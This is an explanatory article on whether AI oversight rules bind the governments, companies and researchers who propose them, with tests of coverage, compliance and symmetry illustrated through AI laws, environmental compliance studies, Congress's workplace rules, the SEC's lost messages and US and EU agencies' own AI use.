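# Applying AI oversight proposals to the people who propose them

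## What does it mean to apply an oversight proposal to its proposers?

An AI oversight proposal is a plan for checking how people build and use artificial intelligence, and for fixing what goes wrong. It can be a bill, a company policy, an academic paper or a think tank's recommendations. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American examples: a statement by OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), a framework from three civil society groups, an academic preprint, a California bill and a plan from members of Congress. Few proposers are wholly outside what they want to govern, because companies build AI, government offices buy it, and researchers and campaigners use it to write.

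Self-application means holding the proposer of a rule, whether a government, a company, an evaluator or a researcher, to that rule or to the nearest equivalent that fits the proposer's position. An equivalent is often needed because many proposers do not do the exact thing they want to regulate. A legislature that writes rules for AI developers, for example, usually develops no AI. But it may run AI systems in its own offices, and then one can ask whether it reports their failures as it wants developers to report theirs.

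*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control prevents failures before or while a system runs. Oversight works after the fact or at the level of policy. It involves detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving others a reason to avoid the next failure. Accident reporting is oversight in this sense. Receiving a report doesn't itself prevent a failure, so the report's value depends on what somebody then does with it.

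### The terms and the laws

Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or slightly beyond the current state of the art. Lawmakers in California and New York needed a measurable definition, so they defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a developer might promise tighter security once a model can give expert help with making a biological weapon.

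Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it, and distinguishes it from development, when the system is not yet doing useful work. The model need not be secret. The paper's first example is Claude Code, a programming tool that the AI company Anthropic sells and can also connect to its own private code.

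An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company host a team of these evaluators, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Timing is part of the case for this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, are too late to catch problems that start during internal deployment. Apollo, which tests AI models for developers, is itself preparing to do embedded evaluation.

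Three laws come up repeatedly in this subject.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The law also extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
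- **New York's RAISE Act** imposes much the same duties, often in the same words, but with 72 hours for reporting an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm briefing.
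- **The EU AI Act** is much broader. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing from October 2026, describes two scales: lawmakers sort AI systems by the risk they pose, and general-purpose models by what they can do. Under the Act and its code of practice, providers of the most capable models need a safety framework and must report serious incidents. Parts of the Act already apply, and the rest will by 2028.

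Kwon and Casper find gaps in how all three laws reach internal deployment.

### A worked example: the 72-hour rule

A hypothetical policy institute that studies AI accidents publishes a proposal with one rule. Any organisation that uses an AI system in its work must report a serious error by that system to a public registry within 72 hours of discovering it. An error is serious if somebody outside the organisation relied on it. The institute uses AI to draft its reports, which go to government ministries.

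The institute's invented rule has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's but covers far more. New York requires reports only from developers, and only for grave incidents. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The institute's rule would require a report even for a made-up statistic in a briefing.

The first step is to check whether the rule already covers the proposer. The institute uses AI and its rule is about users, so the rule applies to it directly. If the institute had proposed a rule for companies that train AI models, one would have to look for the closest equivalent in its own work, which might be publishing the errors in its AI-assisted research.

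The coverage test is whether the rule, as written, applies to its proposer. "Any organisation that uses an AI system" clearly includes the institute. If the draft had instead said "any company that sells a product or service made with AI", the institute would have fallen outside it, perhaps without anyone intending that, because it is a charity and gives its reports away.

Definitions in real statutes can also exclude the proposer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and its definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. So if the State of New York trained a frontier model, it would not be a frontier developer under its own act. Separate clauses exempt Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps to fund, and New York's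 accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

**Compliance.** If the rule does apply to the proposer, the next step is to check whether the proposer has followed it. Suppose the institute's log for last year lists four serious errors. Staff reported three of them on time. The fourth was an AI-invented court case in a briefing for a ministry of justice. An editor corrected it on the website but told no one, so the institute complied in three cases out of four.

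Even this simple count depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a reader writes on Monday to say that a figure looks wrong, the editor confirms it on Thursday, and the report goes to the registry on Saturday. The institute was on time if the count starts on Thursday, but about two days late if it starts on Monday. New York's legislators start the clock either when the developer determines that an incident has happened or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by putting off the formal finding. The compliance test also depends on there being a log at all. An institute that never checks its AI-written reports will have no errors on record, which is very little evidence that the reports contain none.

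**Symmetry.** The symmetry test extends suspicion to the registry as well as the institute. The rule passes if it still works when its overseers are as fallible and self-interested as the people they oversee.

Suppose the registry's staff, like the institute's, mean well but are behind with their work and overlook one report in four. If their lapses are independent of the institute's, the share of serious errors that gets any attention is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56%. The institute could try to fix the rule by requiring that a second copy of each report go to whoever relied on the faulty text. If these readers also overlook one report in four, independently of the registry, both recipients miss only one in sixteen, and the share rises to 3/4 × 15/16, or about 70%. More readers can't raise it above 75%, because a quarter of the errors never leave the institute. The gain from a second reader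 would also be smaller if both recipients used the same AI tool to sort their mail, since they may well miss the same reports.

Even someone who files every report promptly does little good if they cannot tell which ones matter. Manheim and Homewood stress that overseers have to understand a system well enough to recognise a failure, and that a person whose job is to approve a machine's decisions can end up as little more than a formality.

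If the office that receives incident reports under New York's reporting rule were careless, outsiders would have trouble finding out. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the office to review every report from a developer but sets no deadline for doing so, while the developer has 72 hours to report. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, so an incident it never reviewed need not appear there. None of this is evidence that the office will be careless. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the rule relies less on the office, because the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

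Some proposals already contain half of this idea. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a civil society framework that Narayanan and colleagues examined, is named after a computer security practice in which a network keeps verifying every user. In the AI version, as they explain it, the government must keep constant watch on companies. The framework's distrust is directed only at companies, so the symmetry test would have its readers ask what happens when the agencies and auditors watching them are no more reliable than they are.

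### Passing one test and failing another

The three results can come apart in almost any combination, which is the reason for keeping them separate.

Under the narrower draft, which covers only companies with something to sell, the institute's staff might still report every error within a day. The rule would fail the coverage test anyway. The compliance test would not strictly apply, because the institute would have no duty to comply with, and its next director could end the practice without breaking any rule. Such voluntary conduct is common in AI, because companies often propose rules that no legislature has yet passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation for frontier developers and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He had earlier committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators while asking governments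 to require the same of other frontier companies. The month after that commitment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is plainly in the position that its proposal describes, and one can begin to check its record, even though only its own promise binds it.

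Or suppose the rule covers the institute and the institute complies perfectly, but the registry has not opened a report since March. The rule achieves nothing, and nobody would learn this by studying the institute.

In the reverse case, the institute hides its fourth error, but the ministry of justice spots the invented court case. The rule lets anyone who relied on a faulty text report it directly to the registry, and the ministry does. The registry writes to the institute, which has to admit the error. The institute has failed the compliance test because the rule worked on an organisation that was trying to get round it.

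OpenAI's 2023 statement deals mainly with the company's own internal governance, as Narayanan and colleagues note, so it passes the coverage test almost automatically. Symmetry is harder to establish because, although outside testers take part, OpenAI's own teams do most of the work of overseeing the company, and a board it shares with Microsoft decides whether to release a model.

### What can happen to the rule

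Proposers who find that their own rule applies to them and is inconvenient have four options. They can keep the rule as it is. They can weaken it for everyone, as the institute would if it extended the 72-hour deadline to 30 days or quietly narrowed the meaning of "serious". They can exempt themselves and leave everyone else bound, for example by adding a clause for non-profit research. Or they can drop the rule.

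These labels describe what happened to a rule, and the change may have been made for good reasons. Thirty days might be the better deadline. New York's amendment of the RAISE Act is a clear example of weakening, at least in its penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. That brought the act closer to California's. The act never bound the legislators, so they were not easing a burden on themselves. The clause on Empire AI is closer to an exemption in the sense meant here, because the state that wrote the rule also helps fund the consortium.

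Robustness is a rule's capacity to stay in force and keep its effect when the people bound by it have reason to evade it. The 72-hour rule would lack robustness if it stayed on the books for twenty years while users learned to describe every error as minor, or if it worked very well for one year and disappeared the next, after the first embarrassing report about a powerful ministry.

### How this differs from a charge of hypocrisy

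Someone who learns about the institute's fourth error will probably call its director a hypocrite. This is a claim about the director herself, that she demands one thing of others and does another, so perhaps she never meant what she demanded. Nobody could settle it without knowing what she knew about the error and what she intended.

Self-application tests the rule, so it can reveal a problem even when nobody is a hypocrite. If the drafter wrote "company" out of habit and so left the institute outside its own rule, the rule fails the coverage test even if everyone involved is sincere. Conversely, the director may be a hypocrite who hid the error on purpose, while the rule covers her, catches her and would still work under a careless registry. Whether her conduct is a reason to reject her proposal is a separate question, outside the scope of all three tests.

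## Do governments obey the rules they write?

Governments ran power plants, hospitals and waterworks that had to meet the government's own environmental laws long before any public body used AI. In the United States, many of these facilities have private counterparts subject to the same statutes, so researchers can compare the two. The public ones break the rules more often on most measures, but the gaps are small in absolute terms, and studies disagree about whether regulators treat them more leniently.

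### Public and private facilities under the same law

The main comparison is Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015). It uses federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

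They chose these facilities because a public hospital and a private one do much the same work and have much the same pollution to control. Comparing a town's incinerator with a company's aluminium smelter would reveal little about the effect of ownership. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For air pollution, the other factors included whether the facility was a major polluter, how often regulators had recently inspected and punished it, whether it had broken the rules the year before, and the income, poverty and racial makeup of its county. For water, they included the size of the utility and the source of its supply. The researchers also accounted for differences between states and between years.

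The air records contain two grades of violation. "General noncompliance" is any breach, including a procedural one. A "high-priority violator" is failing to meet a core obligation, usually a pollution standard, and often persistently. Water utilities commit a health violation when they exceed a contaminant limit or skip a required treatment, and a monitoring violation when they miss a test or report late. Konisky and Teodoro estimated these gaps between public facilities and similar private ones:

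| Outcome | Public facilities, relative to private | Absolute gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General noncompliance (air) | 9% more likely | about 1 percentage point | yes |
| High-priority violator (air) | 20% more likely | about 1 percentage point | yes |
| Health violations (water) | 14% more | 0.02 per utility per year | yes |
| Monitoring violations (water) | 29% more | 0.18 per utility per year | yes |
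| Any sanction, among air violators | 1% less likely | close to zero | no |
| A fine, among air violators | 20% less likely | about 5 percentage points | yes |
| Formal enforcement, among water violators | 3% less likely | about 3 percentage points | no |

The 20% gap in high-priority violations means that public ownership adds roughly one violator per hundred facilities, because only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year. A facility's own history matters far more, since breaking the rules in one year raised the chance of general noncompliance in the next by about 52 percentage points. Konisky and Teodoro note that controlling for the previous year probably makes the effect of ownership look smaller than it is.

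The evidence on penalties is weaker, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. For formal enforcement against water utilities, a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro count this gap as evidence anyway, because their records cover nearly every relevant facility rather than a sample. This addresses the risk of an unusual sample, but chance could still have affected which violations drew a formal response in those four years.

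The air results also depend on comparing similar facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the analysis to every facility in the federal reporting system, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read the study's detailed results as broadly matching their own.

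Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public utilities, while the federal government owned 15 and 73. Congress and a federal agency wrote the rules, so the study is good evidence about whether governments obey government rules, but much weaker evidence about whether the people who write a rule obey it.

### Why a public agency might not comply

Long before there was data, people suspected that governments don't obey the rules they write. *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, examines cases where one government agency has to change another's behaviour. As Konisky and Teodoro summarise the argument, a public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, so it can easily seek an exemption and has a good chance of getting one. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public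 enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation may have to leave more of the economy in private hands.

The standard example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity. It resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam and lost repeatedly before regulators and in court. Then Congress exempted the dam. Robert Durant studied the authority's equally stubborn resistance to the clean air and clean water laws but was optimistic that government could regulate itself.

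In Konisky and Teodoro's version of the older argument, a facility complies if complying costs less than it can expect to lose by violating. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for doing without it is $2 million. A private utility with a 60% chance of having to pay the fine expects to lose $1.2 million, so it buys the filter. A public utility with a 40% chance expects to lose $800,000, so it doesn't. Complying may also require the public manager to persuade a council to raise water bills, which a private manager can more easily avoid.

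The regulator makes a similar calculation about whether to punish. A public agency is more likely to appeal successfully to the courts or the legislature if it is punished. The regulator may also depend on the agency for an essential service, or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants.

Teodoro and Konisky (2015) observe in *Environmental Regulation*, a short policy brief, that a fine on a public agency penalises the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close the agency. In their example, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting. They suggest subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership in the regulated agencies, changes to regulators' incentives, and privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental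 regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

This explanation fits the gaps in violations and fines, but the records can't confirm it because they show only who broke the rules and who paid, not why a manager delayed a repair or an inspector didn't penalize a violation. Konisky and Teodoro call for case studies of how regulators make these decisions. Some public hospitals and utilities may also do worse because they have to serve places that private firms avoid, and the county-level statistics would only partly account for that.

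### Evidence that public managers do respond

Two economists, Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, found that water pollution violations fell after a regulator acted, which suggests that fines and orders do work on public agencies. The KU Institute for Policy and Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their study, which followed 2,515 large facilities that discharged wastewater under the Clean Water Act in six states from September 1997 to January 2016. Governments owned 1,787 of them, including 1,346 municipal treatment plants.

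Earnhart and Jacobson found that enforcement against a government-owned facility led to fewer violations there afterwards, but they found no significant effect at private facilities. They suggest that institutional and non-financial pressures may influence public managers more than the size of a penalty does. An official order may even help a public manager with the political problem that Konisky and Teodoro describe, by giving them something to show a council that has refused to pay for repairs.

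The finding shows only how a facility reacts to its own punishment, not whether the law deters it. A private plant that already complies for fear of a fine has less room to improve after receiving one. The result therefore gives good reason to doubt that enforcement is wasted on public bodies, but little reason to think that private firms ignore the law.

How often public facilities break the rules depends largely on the kind of facility. Municipal treatment plants broke their discharge limits more often than private facilities, but were more diligent about reporting. Some of the causes seem to lie outside their managers' control, since a city can hardly refuse its residents' sewage. Other government-owned facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke their limits less often than private ones. Under the air law, however, Konisky and Teodoro found that public hospitals and power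 plants committed violations more often than private ones, so the effect of public ownership can vary even within one type of facility.

The two studies also reach different results on leniency. Regulators took action against municipal treatment plants more often than against private facilities. But plants with more violations give regulators more to act on, and Konisky and Teodoro compared only facilities already in violation. The other government-owned facilities received less attention than private ones, which is closer to what Wilson and Rachal would have predicted.

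Studies of drinking water also disagree about whether public systems commit more monitoring and reporting violations than private ones. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used more than two million violation records and found that public systems committed fewer of these violations but more health violations. Konisky and Teodoro had found that public systems committed more of both. Size may explain some of the difference, because Konisky and Teodoro left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. The larger utilities they studied averaged less than one violation a year, so most of the two million records must come from smaller systems.

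The disagreement affects how to read the health figures. Fu, Liu and Swallow found that many private systems that missed a required water sample never submitted it later. They suspect that some utilities accept a monitoring violation to avoid discovering a health violation, which would cost them more. If so, private systems have more health violations than the figures show.

### Congress and its own employees

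Members of the US Congress can write laws that might also bind them. Congress exempted itself from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which includes minimum-wage rules, and from later laws, including those against discrimination. Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make* (2025) notes that the exemption also covered the Capitol's cleaners and police officers, and researchers at the Library of Congress. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Should Congress Be Above the Law?*, the practice drew national attention in the mid-1970s, when it emerged that a congressional placement office had accepted discriminatory requests from members who were hiring.

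Congress failed the coverage test for more than half a century by exempting itself from workplace laws. Its defenders argued that the separation of powers prevented any executive or judicial agency from regulating the legislature's workplaces. Senator Charles Grassley, who spent years trying to end the exemption, thought his colleagues mostly didn't want the trouble of complying.

In their 1994 election campaign, Republicans promised to end Congress's exemption from laws it had passed for others. The Congressional Accountability Act then passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 390 to 0, and became law in January 1995. According to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, which administers the act, it applied eleven labour and employment laws to more than 20,000 congressional employees. The office traces the principle that lawmakers should live under their own laws to James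 Madison. Congress put the office inside the legislative branch to avoid the constitutional objection to the executive branch enforcing these laws against Congress.

Staff used to chain the Capitol's outer doors at night, and the cleaners complained that a fire would trap them. The office's inspections led to changes at those doors and at other obstacles to evacuation. In 1998 the office issued citations over flammable liquids, and the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the buildings, began to clean up its chemical storage.

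The act left gaps. Some of the detailed regulations that the office drafts for Congress have no effect until Congress approves them. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Compliance* (2017), which uses the office's earlier name, lists rules on family leave, disability access and the job rights of returning service members that were still unapproved 22 years after the act passed. At the time, the office was also asking Congress to extend whistleblower protection to congressional employees. The House did not approve union rights for members' staff until 2022, and the Senate had not done so as of January 2025.

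The act does less well on the symmetry test. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the office's board, so the employers choose the people who oversee them. Kevin Mulshine, an early senior adviser at the office, told Roll Call that he left after about two years because his colleagues waited for complaints instead of seeking out problems, and that it remains passive. Grassley is satisfied with how it has worked. The public record makes it hard to tell who is right. Employees filed 59 claims in 2023, two of them against House members' offices, but the office doesn't name the members. The low number could mean that Congress is a good employer or that its employees don't know where to complain. Since a 2018 reform, the public has been able to learn which members' offices have paid awards or settlements from a taxpayer-funded account, and how much.

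Grassley had expected lawmakers to trim labour laws once they felt the burden of complying with them. They mostly left the laws alone, and the changes they did make added protections. He had also wanted the same laws to apply to federal judges, but now says the courts can police themselves.

### Congress and the health exchanges

The Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in 2010, included a rule for Congress itself. The federal government could offer members and their staff only health plans created under the act or sold on its exchanges, which are marketplaces for health insurance. Until 2014 they had used the same insurance programme as other federal employees. *Health Benefits for Members of Congress and Designated Congressional Staff* (Cornell, 2017) explains that the clause doesn't oblige anyone to enrol. A member can get insurance elsewhere, such as through a spouse's job, but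 exchange plans are the only ones offered as a benefit of office.

The Office of Personnel Management, which runs benefits for federal employees, had to write rules to implement the clause. Some people asked it to apply the clause only to members and staff hired from 2014 onwards. The agency's *Federal Employees Health Benefits Program* (2013) records that it refused because it read the statute as clearly covering everyone, regardless of hiring date.

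It was more lenient about money, sending members and their staff to the District of Columbia's exchange for small businesses, where the government could keep contributing as their employer. The government pays 72% of the average premium in the ordinary federal programme, capped at 75% of the price of the chosen plan.

Whether this weakened the rule depends on whose position members were supposed to share. People who buy their own insurance on an exchange have no employer to help pay for it, but employees of a small firm that uses a business exchange may well get such help. Without the contribution, members would have been worse off than most people who get insurance through their jobs. Even with it, older members pay more than younger ones for the same plan, because premiums on the Washington exchange rise with age and the government's maximum contribution doesn't. The ordinary federal programme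 charges everyone in a plan the same premium.

The clause covers staff less well than members. The statute applies to people who work for a member's "official office", and the Office of Personnel Management let each member's office decide which employees those are, saying it would not interfere. An office can therefore let an employee stay in the ordinary federal programme by not designating them, so the clause passes the coverage test for members but only partly for their staff. It fails the symmetry test because it works only if offices apply the definition honestly. Both the contribution and the offices' discretion were still in place in January 2017, three years after the requirement took effect.

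### The securities regulator's lost messages

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had fined firms over their record-keeping before it lost nearly a year of its own chair's text messages. Federal law requires every agency, including the SEC, to preserve records of its official business, which can include texts. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) shows how the SEC failed to comply without anyone intending to destroy a record.

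On July 6, 2023, the official phone of Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, stopped connecting to the system that managed the agency's devices. The phone otherwise worked normally, and he kept using it. In August the technology office began to wipe any device that had not connected for 45 days, wrongly assuming that nobody was using such phones. The office had introduced the policy as an emergency change, which needed only lower-level approval, and later conceded that there had been no emergency. Four internal reports listed Gensler's phone as inactive, and an automatic email warned a contractor, but nobody acted.

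On September 6, the system wiped only the agency's own applications from the chair's phone, so the texts were still recoverable. Staff then hurriedly did a factory reset to get the phone working again. The reset erased everything on it, including the logs that might have explained the fault. The last backup was from October 18, 2022. Most of the SEC's other senior officials had no backup of their texts since that month either, so the agency could have lost many more.

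The SEC's technology office took about four months to tell the inspector general about the loss, and the agency did not notify the National Archives, which oversees federal records, until June 2025. The agency also paid a contractor about $53,000 for a report on what had gone wrong, but the inspector general found the report inadequate.

The symmetry test gives a better result here. The SEC's inspector general works inside the agency but published a detailed account of its failures, including those in the agency's investigation of itself. The consequences were mild, however. The SEC received five recommendations, although it can fine a private firm that loses its records. Konisky and Teodoro's point about fines applies, since taxpayers would have paid any penalty.

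The SEC accepted all five recommendations. It had already turned off text messaging for most staff and improved its backups for senior officials. However, it could recover only some of the lost messages, and the missing ones may affect its answers to freedom of information requests. By May 2026, according to the SEC's *Management Report to Accompany the Office of Inspector General Semiannual Report* (2026), it had finished work on four of the recommendations, which the inspector general was reviewing, and expected to finish the fifth that summer. It was also still working on a November 2022 recommendation about information security.

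## Do the bodies that regulate AI follow their own rules when they use it?

Governments that write rules for AI also use it to score prisoners, detect benefit fraud and help review drugs. The EU, the US federal government, California and the UK have all made rules for their own systems, so they largely pass the coverage test, but their compliance is less consistent. In the US and UK, the office that uses a system often decides whether the rules apply to it, and outsiders can rarely check that decision.

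### EU institutions under the AI Act

The AI Act covers the EU's own institutions, agencies and other bodies when their AI systems fall within its scope. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, supervises them under the Act and also enforces data protection law against them. According to its web page *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the EDPS monitors whether they comply and can, under certain conditions, fine those that don't.

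The maximum fines are far lower than for companies. The EU AI Act's *Article 100* sets them for EU institutions, and Article 99 for everyone else:

| Breach | Maximum for an EU institution | Maximum for a company | Ratio of the fixed sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a prohibited way | €1.5 million | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | about 23 to 1 |
| Breaking other requirements | €750,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 20 to 1 |

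The percentages give the higher maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million, so the real gap is often much wider. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million for a prohibited use of AI, 467 times the European Commission's maximum fine.

The lower limits on fines are defensible, since taxpayers would pay them. A fine of €1.5 million is a weak financial threat to an institution as large as the Commission, but official pressure may matter more than the amount, as Earnhart and Jacobson suggested about water pollution.

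Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) assesses certain high-risk systems intended for EU institutions, including those that identify people remotely from their biometric data or try to recognise their emotions (EDPS, 2026). It could approve a face recognition system and later have to decide whether the same system broke the law. If it did, the EDPS might have to admit that its own assessment was wrong. The EDPS is also an EU body, so the Act covers its own use of AI.

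### The Commission's data protection record

EU institutions have been subject to fines under the AI Act only since August 2025, so there is little enforcement to judge. The enforcement record on data protection is longer. EU institutions have their own data protection regulation, a counterpart to the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies.

In May 2021 the EDPS began to investigate how the Commission, which proposes EU laws, was using the office software Microsoft 365. The EDPS's *European Commission’s use of M365 infringes data protection rules* (2024) traces the investigation to Schrems II, a 2020 judgment in which the EU's top court restricted transfers of personal data to the United States. The EDPS found several infringements in March 2024. According to ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use*, the EDPS ordered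 the Commission to stop the software from sending data to Microsoft and its affiliates outside the EU, and to make its use of the software comply with the law. The deadline for both was December 9, 2024.

Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported that the Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court. Meanwhile, the Commission took steps to comply. According to a letter from the EDPS (2025) to the Commission, the EDPS received a compliance report on December 6, three days before the deadline, and officials from both sides then met regularly to clarify it. In early July 2025 the Commission wrote again about additional measures, some already in place and others scheduled. Later that month, the EDPS announced that the Commission had demonstrated compliance (*European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance*, 2025).

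PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticised the timing. A few weeks earlier, a Microsoft executive had told French lawmakers under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French authorisation. His testimony is evidence of a continuing risk, but it doesn't show that the Commission was still breaking the rules the EDPS had examined. The Commission had broken a rule, and its supervisor got it to change more than four years after the investigation began.

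Individuals can also take the Commission to court. A German citizen named Bindl sued over his visits in 2021 and 2022 to the website of the Conference on the Future of Europe, which the Commission ran. The login page offered a "Sign in with Facebook" link. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the link had created the conditions for sending his IP address, which identifies a device online, to Facebook's owner, Meta, and ordered the Commission to pay him damages (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor*, 2025).

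According to *Bindl v Commission*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, the transfer was unlawful because the EU had no decision in force at the time recognising American data protection as adequate, and the Commission had arranged no other safeguard, such as standard contract terms. Bindl won the €400 he had asked for over the transfer but lost his other claims. The case let someone outside the EU's institutions enforce the rule against the Commission without waiting for the EDPS to act. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the judgment as under appeal.

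### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The main rule for US agencies is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but to take extra care with "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can qualify even if a human oversees the decision.

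Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test the AI before deploying it;
- assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for harm and poor performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
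- let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that could not meet these requirements for a particular use had to stop it safely.

The memo does well on the coverage test because it applies to independent regulators and to the Executive Office of the President, which includes the budget office that issued it. Its main gaps are in security. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices. It also exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer approves them.

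The rules do less well on the symmetry test because an agency mostly checks itself. Its own officials decide whether a use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, but the reviewer works for the same agency and is independent only in that they had no part in developing the system. The budget office provides some outside supervision. Agencies must report each waiver to it within 30 days and give it their reasoning on other classifications if it asks. They must also publish summaries.

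After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact AI uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in the compliance details for all 90, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported that it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short.

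Other agencies removed the duty by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The new labels may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that wanted to avoid the work would make the same change, so the label alone doesn't show why it was made.

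Some agencies had not finished meeting the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. Formal waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

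The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. They may still have safeguards, but the missing information matters at Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said this was no excuse because officials had known the deadline was coming.

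Even so, the Trump administration kept many of the safeguards in President Biden's memo when it replaced it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, took this as evidence of wide support for them. Anex-Ries also noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under Biden, and saw those two years of preparation as a reason to expect more from them.

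### California's inventory

California passed a law in 2023, AB 302, to find out which AI systems the state was using. It requires the state's technology department to publish a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems in state agencies, including the department itself. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice.

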